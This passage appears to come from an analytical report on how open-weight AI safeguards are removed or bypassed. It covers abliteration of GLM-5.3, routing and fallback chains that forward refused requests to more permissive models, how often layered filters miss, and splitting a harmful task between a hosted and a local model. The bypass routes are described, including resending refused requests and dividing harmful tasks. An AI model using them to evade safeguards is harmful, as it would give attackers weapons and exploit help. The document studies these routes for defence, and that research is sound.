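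CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 was less favorable. Vonk reports that CAISI put the model about four months behind the best American models in cyber ability, with 61.1% on ExploitBench against 100% for the leader. CAISI gave partial credit and took the best of three attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The overall findings are still roughly consistent. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, so a model about four months behind the leaders should be close to Mythos Preview.

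Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, ends its report by calling on governments to test the model's successors. Vonk suggests that the concern may be both real and commercially convenient. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its phrase "without meaningful safeguards", since the unaltered model refuses plainly harmful requests about as often as Claude does. It is less of a reason to doubt the rates after abliteration, because anyone with the hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test.

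Tom's Hardware includes no response from Z.ai to the findings. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said when it announced the model in August that it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai may well have built all three without contradicting Anthropic's results, because the screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's servers and only the training comes with the weights.

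### Does removing refusals damage the model?

There is little sign that abliteration made GLM-5.3 much worse at other tasks, which would have partly defeated its purpose. Vonk reports no drop on science questions, and Kumari writes that the model still performed most of its normal tasks. A science test is a limited check because its questions are short, and small errors do more harm in a job that runs for hours, such as building an exploit.

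Studies of smaller models have found larger losses on some tests. Arditi and colleagues saw little change on most tests of ability, but their altered models did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) applied four tools to models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found that mathematical reasoning declined most. Changes in mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. The damage therefore seems to be avoidable and to come mostly from careless work. Many of the altered models available for download are probably worse than the originals, but a user can compare several versions and keep the best.

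### How easy stripped models are to get

Most people who want a stripped model will download one rather than make it. Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models now outnumber those stripped in other ways. The count is a better measure of supply than of danger, because it probably includes many near-copies of the same few models, and some of the originals were too weak to give much dangerous help.

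New tools explain much of the growth. Abliteration used to require an understanding of a model's internals, but free software now automates it. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, in The Irish Times, reports that the Financial Times used one such tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and that the altered model answered questions the original had refused. The newspaper and Alice, an AI security company, also tested a stripped version of Google's Gemma 3, which answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The tests showed that the models complied, which is easier to establish than whether their answers would have worked.

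The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These figures are his own, and download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one person or automated system can download it many times. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it evaluates its models before launch.

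Hardware used to limit who could run the largest models with their refusals removed, but paid services are now weakening that limit. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers a modified GLM-5.3 through a web browser or an API, so customers don't need accelerators or the skill to alter the weights. The company says it wants to let defenders reproduce attackers' behaviour. Some security firms value such models for testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. Like other hosts, the company could check accounts and filter requests. It offers a moderation layer that customers can set up themselves and says it is working on preventing violence, but it has not yet added strong identity checks.

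People also have legitimate uses for models whose refusals have been removed. WXXI News mentions police forces that might simulate terrorist attacks and researchers who study security. Weidmann objects more broadly that a handful of companies decide what a model may discuss. His argument has some force for fiction or politics, where refusals can be clumsy and the harm from an answer is slight. It is much weaker for biological weapons, where almost nobody has a good reason to ask for help and one success could be catastrophic. Abliteration suppresses refusals in general, so it affects both kinds of request.

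### Training refusals to survive tampering

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove through tamper-resistant training. They repeatedly simulate fine-tuning attacks on the model's safeguards and adjust the original weights so that such attacks fail. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported safeguards that lasted through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Ordinary refusal training often fails after far fewer steps.

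However, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests on this method and one other, and found that small changes in how the attacker fine-tuned the model could defeat both. The developer must fix the weights before release and can train only against the attacks it thought to simulate. Attackers can then try as many variations as they like on their own machines, where nobody monitors them or can cut off their access. Passing its own developer's tests is therefore weak evidence that a method will withstand other attacks.

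Another approach targets abliteration in particular. Abu Shairah and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained models to explain at some length why they were declining. They intended this to spread the refusal more widely through the model's activity, so that removing one direction would have less effect. Refusal rates then fell by at most 10% after abliteration, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models. This would stop someone who relies on an automated tool made for the usual kind of refusal, but probably not someone who switches to fine-tuning, and toolmakers can adapt once a defence becomes common.

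Tamper-resistance methods may still be worth using, because a safeguard that breaks the standard tools would delay the many people who want a model without refusals and have little technical skill. But the delay ends for everyone once one capable person removes the refusals and uploads the modified model.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also filter the training text, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal if its refusals are removed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which an automated system had removed material relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of relevant text,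 over 10,000 steps, did not fully restore that knowledge. Filtering was more than ten times as durable as the safeguards that developers add after the main training.

This is the most encouraging result among the remedies, because abliteration cannot recover what a model never learned. Someone who tries to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning has to collect the material and pay for a long training run, and a person able to gather that much specialist text may have little need for the model's help.

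The same study found filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its context, for instance in documents that a search tool had retrieved. An agent with web access could look up part of what the filter removed. Filtering therefore protects most against a person who would rely on the model's memory, and less against one who already knows which papers to supply.

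*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found a similar but smaller effect. Filtering removed about a third of a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction, without a significant loss elsewhere. The model had been only slightly better than chance before filtering, so its raw accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Both studies used models far smaller than GLM-5.3, so neither could rule out that a much larger model might piece together some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology and chemistry.

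Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raises a different objection in The Irish Times, that removing dangerous material could leave a model naive and unable to tell when someone is using it maliciously. This is a real drawback for a hosted model, which needs to recognise a suspicious request to refuse it. It matters less when someone has removed the refusals from a model on their own machine, because recognising harm no longer prevents anything there. A developer could also filter out the technical detail of a threat but keep enough general description for the model to recognise it, though it is unclear how well this would work.

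Filtering helps least with cyber attacks, which is where GLM-5.3 causes the most concern. Dangerous biology is a fairly narrow specialism, but a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has most of what it needs to exploit them. Developers also want models that can find vulnerabilities. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to do this by having it practise cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer could leave out that extra practice, but the model would be less useful to defenders. Filtering out the rest of the skill would also make the model much less useful for programming.

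### Testing the worst version before release

If a developer cannot prevent the removal of refusals, it can still find out beforehand what removal would expose. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They also trained it on hacking competitions in which it had to break into test systems.

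The resulting models did worse than o3, which OpenAI hosts and had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both subjects. The altered gpt-oss was sometimes slightly better in biology than other open-weight models but did not advance much beyond them. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

A test like this is much more informative than a refusal rate, because it assumes that attackers will remove the refusals. Letting the model browse also tested for the weakness that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in filtering. But the result depends on how hard the developer tries, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to stop early. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers, so its failure to produce a dangerous version is fairly reassuring about the risk at the time of the test. However, attackers have years to combine the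 same weights with better tools and training methods, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if they succeed.

Comparing a new model with those already available has another problem. If each developer releases a model because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the danger can grow a lot without any single release seeming to add much. A fixed limit on risk avoids this. Meta's policy, according to a person close to the company cited by The Irish Times, is not to release versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. For open weights, such a rule is weak if the developer counts trained refusals as a sufficient reduction, because a downloader can remove them for a few thousand dollars or less.

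GLM-5.3 is a harder case than gpt-oss. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, but stronger refusals do little to stop someone who edits the weights. A worst-case test then would have had to measure how well the model could build exploits with its refusals removed. If Anthropic's figures are right, the results would have been close to those of the model Anthropic had decided not to release to the public.

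## What happens to a refusal when models are chained?

Connecting models can get around a model's refusals, as altering its weights can, but without changing any of the models. If one model refuses a request and the application forwards it to another, the user still gets an answer if the second model provides one. How much this matters depends on what causes the application to forward the request, how capable the next model is, and how readily it refuses.

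### What the next model receives

Many applications use a router, which picks one model for each request, usually to save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) surveys these routers and finds that they treat every query in isolation and differ mainly in how they predict the quality and cost of each model's answer. The chosen model receives the request and any earlier conversation the application attaches. No model has refused yet, so there is no refusal to pass on. But routing by price can determine which safeguards apply to a request. If the insurer from the first section used its local model as the cheap option, a harmful request that looked easy would go to that model, and the hosted provider's filters would never run on it.

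Users may be able to influence a router's choice of model through their wording. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) therefore recommends that routers rely on information the application controls, such as the declared type of task, the account tier and a fixed list of safety overrides.

In a fallback, the application sends a request that one model has refused to a backup model. The backup normally receives the same text as the first model, with no notice of the refusal unless the developer adds one. Without that notice, it is like a pharmacist who doesn't know to look more carefully at a prescription that a colleague turned away an hour earlier.

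Some context can also be lost when a backup model takes over. LiteLLM is a program that connects applications to many companies' models. Its documentation, *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, explains that a backup from another provider cannot decrypt the reasoning that the original model produced in earlier turns. LiteLLM drops that reasoning, though it sometimes keeps a readable summary. If the original model had noted something suspicious only in its reasoning, the backup might have to notice it for itself.

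In a planner arrangement, one model divides a job and writes instructions for worker models. A worker knows only what the planner includes, so it may not know what the user originally asked for or that another worker refused a related part. The planner does get the refusal, and it can reword the instruction or try a different worker. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that a single turn can produce several refusals, from an agent and from its subagents, and that the fallback settings on the main request do not carry over to model calls made inside a tool. (The next section covers people who divide a harmful task on purpose.)

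A guard model judges text, and the application acts on the verdict. If the guard blocks a request, the main model never receives it. If the guard blocks an answer, the application usually doesn't notify the main model, which may produce something similar on the next attempt.

In all these arrangements, the companies providing the models still don't receive the user's identity unless the application's developer sends it. If one company's model refuses a request and another's answers it, neither company can see what the other did. Only the application's operator can see both responses. LiteLLM logs which model the client first asked for and how many fallbacks followed, so an operator could look for users whose requests are repeatedly passed to another model. Those two entries alone would not show whether the cause was a refusal or an outage.

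### A weaker backup from the same company

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has a fallback designed as a safeguard. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small group of organisations with some safeguards lifted. Classifiers check requests to Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic said that requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one) went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

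Anthropic now sends biology and chemistry requests to a newer backup model, Opus 5, but still sends offensive cyber requests to Opus 4.8, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Automatic switching is on by default in Anthropic's own apps. The user sees a notice, the answer is labeled with the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back.

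Developers who use the API must turn on the fallback. Anthropic then reruns a refused request on a recommended backup, or on up to three models that the developer names. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted backups for Fable 5, and only Opus 4.8 for Opus 5. When a classifier flags a request as an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, there is no recommended backup and the refusal stands.

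The design is meant to have a less capable model answer the risky requests. The drop in general ability is modest, since Fable 5 was four points ahead of Opus 4.8 on one widely used index, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The drop is probably larger for hacking, because Opus 4.8 came well behind Mythos Preview, an earlier model of Fable's class, in CAISI's exploit tests. Even so, Opus 4.8 got more than a third of the way through CAISI's tasks when its system-level safeguards were off, so Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) went too far in reporting that the model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

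Opus has its own safeguards, but Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so Opus may answer a request that Fable's classifiers blocked. The fallback model is both less strict and less capable, and Anthropic is betting that its lower capability reduces risk more than its looser safeguards increase it.

Anthropic's published tests don't settle whether that bet is right, because they didn't measure what Fable 5 and Opus could do together. Anthropic reports that the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. For those tests, it set Fable to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. This is a sensible way to test the classifiers, but a real user with the fallback on would get Opus's work on the flagged steps and Fable's work on the rest.

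The strongest argument for the fallback is that it makes a strict filter tolerable. Anthropic gives Fable's cyber classifiers a wide "safety margin", so they deliberately block some harmless requests to be surer of catching harmful ones. Early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average includes people who never ask about sensitive subjects. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and does not recommend the model for professional biology research. With the fallback, a security engineer gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, and so has less reason to turn to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did in July.

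Users need to know when the switch happens. According to WinBuzzer (2026), Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that could degrade or alter answers to suspected distillation attempts without telling the user. Anthropic apologised within days and replaced the hidden changes with a visible fallback. Hidden changes would be especially harmful in a pipeline, because the next model would treat a deliberately poor answer as a genuine one.

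Applications built on Claude can still hide the switch from their users. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back* explained that the code editor kept showing Fable 5 even when Opus had written the answer. Evaluators could likewise credit one model with another's work. UK AISI's testing software records which model produced each answer, according to its documentation page *Fallbacks*. The software ignores the fallback setting when Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so the same test can end in a refusal there and an answer elsewhere.

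### A backup from another company

General routing software treats a blocked request more like a technical fault. LiteLLM has a separate type of fallback for content-policy violations. According to its *Fallback Management Endpoints*, this fallback sends content that one model's safety filters rejected to "a model with different content policies". In the example, content rejected by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol goes to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

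OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one API. Its *Model Fallbacks* explains that once a developer supplies a list of backup models, any error can trigger them by default, including a moderation flag. A developer who only wanted protection against outages would therefore also get a fallback for blocked content, perhaps without realising it. One of OpenRouter's examples falls back from Claude Sonnet to MythoMax, a small open-weight model. This shows that the software permits the combination, but the sample question is about the meaning of life, so it doesn't show that MythoMax would answer a dangerous one.

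Sending a request to another company's model does not necessarily lower the safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, might refuse more requests than the OpenAI model it backs up. But when a developer sets up a fallback, LiteLLM doesn't compare how readily the models refuse. It checks that both models exist, that the list has no duplicates and that no model is its own backup. The list can also include local models. In one of LiteLLM's sample configurations, a hosted OpenAI model backs up an open-weight model at a local address, and a developer could just as easily make the local model the backup.

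Such a fallback is useful when a filter makes mistakes. The insurer's letters describe injuries, some from assaults, and a filter might wrongly block a few every week. Another provider's filter might let those letters through, and the clerk would never notice. But the same configuration would also forward a harmful request, because the software can't distinguish a mistaken block from a correct one. OpenRouter lists moderation refusals alongside outages and rate limits as predictable reasons for a request to fail.

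Fallback software responds to signals from the provider, and a trained refusal often doesn't trigger one. When a model declines in its own words, the software treats the reply as a successful answer and doesn't pass the request on. Even Anthropic's server-side fallback runs only after a safety classifier declines a request. Automatic fallback therefore does more to undo filters than to undo trained refusals, though a program that checks only for errors would also miss Anthropic's classifier blocks, which arrive as normal responses with a special label. A developer who wants to undo both can write a check that recognises a refusal and resends the request, and Anthropic's list of permitted backups doesn't prevent that code from calling another company's model.

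### How often a chain answers

Suppose an application recognises every kind of refusal and tries three models in turn until one answers. Suppose also, for illustration, that the strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the moderate model 80% and the lenient model 30%.

The chain refuses only when all three models refuse. If their refusals are independent, meaning that one model's refusal does not change the probability that the others refuse, the chain refuses with probability 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.30, or about 0.23, and answers about 77% of harmful requests. If the refusals overlap completely, meaning that the stricter models refuse everything the most lenient one refuses, the chain answers 70%.

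A chain of this kind is at least as permissive as its most permissive member. The lenient model would answer 70% of the requests by itself, so putting stricter models in front of it cannot bring the total below 70%. The total could also exceed 77%, reaching as much as 95% if the models tended to refuse different requests.

If the models refuse independently, the strict model answers 5% of all harmful requests, the moderate model 19% and the lenient model 53%. More than two thirds of the answers come from the lenient model, so the danger depends mostly on what that model can do. A small, old model at the end of the chain might add little danger. The abliterated GLM-5.3 from the previous section refused about 6% of plainly harmful requests in one test. If it replaced the lenient model, the chain would answer about 95% of harmful requests, and most of the answers would come from one of the most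 capable open-weight models.

Real models probably refuse many of the same requests. The wide gaps between subjects in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot suggest that some subjects trigger refusals in many models and others in few. The chain would then answer closer to 70% of requests than 77%. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to build the chain, because the strict model alone would have answered 5%.

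### Filters that must all approve

Overlap in what the filters miss matters much more when they run in a row, because a request gets through only if every filter approves it. Suppose, again for illustration, that one filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and another blocks 80%. If their misses are independent, 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, of harmful requests get past both. If their misses overlap completely, 10% get past both, the same as with the stronger filter alone.

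Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between:

miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful requests that each filter lets through, and ρ is the correlation between their misses on the same requests. With the figures above, the combined miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A correlation of 0.25 raises it to 5%, two and a half times the rate for independent misses. Full overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67, the highest possible with these rates.

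Wrongful blocks also accumulate. If the filters independently block 2% and 3% of harmless requests, together they block 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%. If the second filter also blocks every harmless request that the first one blocks, the total is 3%.

Developers who add filters usually assume that different mechanisms will make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this by putting seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and running automated attacks using 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a guard model, a filter for unnatural text, and two probes (simple classifiers that read the model's activations).

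To measure how much agreement to expect by default, they ran the same attack several times against the model with no added safeguard. The success of individual requests had a correlation of about 0.62 between runs. When they attacked the safeguards separately, pairs that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, none clearly above that baseline. Controlling for how hard each request was to get answered without any safeguard removed 71% of the association.

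So the failures were far from independent, but nothing in the experiment suggests that particular pairs of safeguards were responsible. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered whichever safeguard is used. These correlations can't be used directly in the formula, because it requires both filters to judge the same text, and each safeguard faced attacks tailored to it.

The tests of the assembled system are more useful to a developer. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted how often attacks would get through by combining the separate measurements, and the actual rate was higher in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. Wrongful refusals were also more common than predicted, at 83% rather than 60%, even though the researchers had set four of the safeguards to block only 1% of a general collection of instructions. A filter's false-alarm rate on one kind of text is evidently a poor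 guide to its rate on another.

Independence is therefore the less realistic assumption. Developers who know only the separate rates in the example should plan for about 10%, not 2%, until they have tested the whole system. The evidence is limited to filters around small, old models (the replication used Llama 2), and it doesn't cover how refusals overlap between different companies' models. But the overlap occurs because some requests are easier than others, which should be true for newer systems too.

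Some services block a request only if two checks both flag it. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads Opus 5's activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to another model, which makes the final judgement. This saves computing and reduces wrongful blocks, but a harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the more careful check. With the same illustrative rates and independent errors, wrongful blocks would fall to 0.06% and misses would rise to 28%. The probe therefore has to be very sensitive. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the better of two probes caught 89% of plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna but none of those optimised by the main attack. Anthropic's probe may be much better, but the result shows how much can depend on the first check.

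### What a guard model adds to a local model

An 8-billion-parameter guard model provided most of the protection in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, cutting the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference, and the sixth lowered the rate to 65%. A different attack succeeded against the guard 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort, so 3% is too optimistic as a general estimate.

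Without an added safeguard, Vicuna gave harmful answers to only 7% of plainly worded requests, and the guard reduced this to roughly zero. The guard therefore helped most when an attacker had already got around the trained refusals. This is encouraging for a business whose model has weak or damaged refusals, for example after fine-tuning. The guard blocked between 96% and 98% of harmful prompts with either model behind it, because it screened prompts independently of the model. It would probably block a similar share in front of an abliterated model, although Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test one.

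Tests of newer guard models are less encouraging. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) measured how much misuse guards caught with false alarms on up to 10% of harmless activity. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of cases in which a user had spread a harmful task over several steps, or 89% when given the benchmark's own list of policies. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 69%. Both did much worse at detecting the hidden instructions used in agent hijacking. Llama Guard 4 caught about half and Qwen3Guard caught 24%. This weakness would matter a great deal for the insurer's claims agent, which reads letters from strangers all day.

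A 10% false-alarm rate is also hard to tolerate. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a guard that caught 83% of harmful requests at that rate would block about 120 harmless requests for every harmful one. The clerks would soon ignore its warnings or ask someone to turn it off.

Guard models that detect harmful content about equally well can differ in how often they flag harmless content. *Exstill* (2026) compares guard models on more than 72,000 items in six languages. Its developers' own 4-billion-parameter guard wrongly flagged 9.8% of harmless items, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The new guard came within one point of the best Qwen3Guard on F1, a score that combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The company was testing its own product, so it has an interest in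 the result. The harmless items also came from safety benchmarks, which often include text chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary business traffic may cause fewer false alarms.

*TRACE* (2026) found similar variety among 18 guard models. Google's ShieldGemma models and an older Llama Guard wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. The guards also had trouble with requests encoded to hide their meaning. A business choosing a guard would do better to test several on its own traffic than to pick the one with the best overall score.

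The guard's position in the pipeline also matters. If the insurer attaches a guard only to its hosted model, a blocked request may fall back to the local model, which has no guard. If the guard instead checks every request before it reaches any model, no model receives a blocked request. If such a guard stops 90% of harmful requests to the three-model chain described above, at most 10% of harmful requests can get an answer, however lenient the last model is.

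## Can models that are each safe alone complete a harmful task together?

A person can divide a harmful task between two models, sending only harmless-looking parts to a hosted model and giving a local model whatever the hosted one would refuse. The chains in the previous section instead passed the whole request from one model to the next. Experiments since 2024 show that dividing the task can work without defeating the hosted model's safeguards. It helps most when the local model complies with harmful requests but is not very capable. It helps less, and sometimes not at all, when the local model could have done the task by itself.

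### Why checking each answer is not enough

The theoretical argument is older than the experiments. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered any mechanism that lets permissible text through and replaces the rest with something like a refusal. They pointed out that a harmful text w consists of smaller expressions e₁ to eₙ arranged in some structure S:

w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ})

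An impermissible output can be made of parts that are each permissible. Ransomware, for example, contains functions that also appear in ordinary software. If a user requests the functions in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards, a filter that checks one conversation at a time has nothing to block. In the extreme case, the parts could be single letters, which any useful model must be able to output.

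The letters example also shows the limit of the argument, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text, so they learn nothing from the model. Splitting a task helps only a person who knows, or can find out, how the parts fit together but cannot produce them. This describes a programmer with little time better than it does a novice.

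Glukhov and colleagues also drew on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour falls into a forbidden class. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly cover real ones, though malware detection is hard in practice for similar reasons. The argument implies that checking single answers cannot guarantee safety, but imperfect checks can still be useful, and how many attackers they would stop remains an open question. They concluded that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security and rely more on access controls and on monitoring users.

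*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a later paper from some of the same researchers, measures how much forbidden information a person could infer from a set of answers, even if every answer is acceptable on its own. It proposes a defence that randomises some responses to put a provable limit on the leakage. But a tighter limit makes the model less useful to everyone, because the randomness also affects answers to harmless questions.

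### Adding a second model

A person using only a strict hosted model cannot complete a task if one part of it is openly harmful. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines what changes when that person also has a weaker model that will do the harmful part.

Their threat model describes an adversary with a set of models, M. At each turn n, the adversary uses the transcript τ of all earlier model choices, prompts and outputs to choose a model mₙ and a prompt xₙ, then receives an output oₙ. The test r(o) equals 1 if the output o is the harmful result the adversary wants and 0 otherwise. The adversary succeeds as soon as r(oₙ) = 1 and fails if this doesn't happen within a fixed number of turns. If M contains only one model, this is ordinary misuse of a single model.

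A definition of misuse must also limit the adversary. Otherwise, someone who could already write the harmful output could ask a model to copy it, and that would count as misuse even though they gained nothing. Jones and colleagues suggest two realistic limits. The adversary may want to automate the work, and so has to fix a strategy in advance, or the task may be too hard for any human.

The threat model also assumes that the adversary can apply the test r to tell whether an output works, and so knows when to stop. That is reasonable for code, which a person can run, but much less so for a chemical procedure, which could take a laboratory and considerable skill to test.

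The strategy depends on a task's hard parts being harmless and its harmful parts being easy, which Jones and colleagues say is true of many harmful tasks. The adversary sends the hard parts to a capable hosted model and the harmful parts to a weak model that will comply. The strategy fails when the hardest step is also openly harmful, because the hosted model will refuse that step and the weak model will get it wrong.

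In the paper's title, "safe" means that the hosted model refuses harmful tasks and that the weak model, though willing, usually fails at them. Together, the two models can complete such tasks despite the hosted model's refusals and the weak model's limitations.

Jones and colleagues tested two ways of dividing tasks. In manual decomposition, a person works out the division once and applies it to every case. In automated decomposition, the weak model proposes harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the hosted model solves them, and the weak model uses those solutions as examples when it attempts the harmful task. Automated decomposition matters more for people without expertise because they don't have to understand the task well enough to divide it.

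### What the combinations achieved

In the largest experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether two models together could produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, which an attacker might try to slip into a shared software project. They used 100 programming exercises with three possible flaws each, for 300 cases. A hosted model wrote secure code for the exercise, and an open-weight model then added the flaw. They tried every pairing of five open-weight models with three hosted ones (Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and GPT-4 judged whether the result both worked and contained the flaw.

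The researchers compared the pairs with two baselines. In one, a single model attempted the whole task at once. In the other, a single model did both steps, which shows whether splitting the task is enough without a second model.

| Open-weight model | Whole task alone | Both steps alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
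| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

None of the Claude models exceeded 3% alone, because they nearly always refused. Splitting the task without a second model made Mistral and Mixtral worse, so the gains in the last column must come from Claude's code.

The gains varied widely. Llama 2 70B rose from 2.0% to 42.7%, a difference far too large to be chance. Mixtral's rise from 25.3% to 31.3% is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Mixtral did no better with Haiku as its partner than alone.

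Llama 2 70B's low score when used alone is odd, because Mistral 7B scored 24.3% with a tenth as many parameters. Jones and colleagues attribute the weak models' failures to lack of ability and report that most of these models nearly always responded. Lack of ability probably doesn't fully explain Llama's score, because it may have avoided or misunderstood some requests for the complete flawed program. If so, part of its gain when combined with another model came from receiving requests it was more likely to accept, and someone could have achieved that part by removing Llama's refusals.

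The other experiments were smaller but found the same pattern:

- For images containing nudity, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced an innocent picture and an open-weight image model edited it. Across three sets of 100 descriptions, the pair succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time, while the best result from a single model was 4%, 2% and 12%. The researchers graded these images themselves without knowing how each had been made.
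- For hacking scripts, they used automated decomposition on 130 tasks. Mixtral completed about 14 tasks alone and 28 with help from Opus. Mistral 7B went from 2.3% to at most 6.2%.
- For manipulative tweets, the aim was to lower a person's opinion of a politician. Combining Mistral 7B with Opus improved the success rate by 5% when the tweets targeted one person and by 33% when they had to work on two people at once.

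The tweet result deserves the least weight because GPT-4 simulated the targets, using histories from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation, and the tweets were not tested on real people. The image result is more convincing because humans did the grading, but the harmful step was a simple edit, and few serious crimes are that easy to complete.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

GPT-4 graded the code by reading it, and code that looks right often fails when run. Jones and colleagues considered expert grading of all 12,000 outputs too expensive, and some of them had trouble judging the answers without AI help. They argue that the jumps are too big for grading errors to explain, which is persuasive for Llama 2 70B. But GPT-4 could still have favoured the combinations if Claude's cleaner code made flawed programs look more complete.

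Claude 3 Opus also wrote the programming exercises and the hacking tasks, so they may suit Claude's strengths. They are tidier than a real attack, in which the attacker has to find out what the target is running and adapt when something fails.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They report that later hosted models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, do not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published. If the hosted model would do the whole task when asked, an attacker has no reason to split it. They also note that Jones and colleagues did not compare splitting with established jailbreaks. Jones and colleagues had conceded that a good jailbreak might do better on some of their tasks, but they expected splitting to remain possible even if jailbreaks became expensive or stopped working.

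All the models in the original experiments are now obsolete, so the percentages can't be used to estimate current risk. Because the strategy doesn't depend on any particular model, it matters more whether newer pairs of models show the same effect.

### A test on questions that newer models refuse

To address their own objection, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues generated thousands of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They kept 50 that Claude refused to answer, that weak open-weight models usually got wrong, and that several strong models that did not refuse answered the same way. They then had a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question into parts, send the parts to a hosted model, and use the replies to choose an answer.

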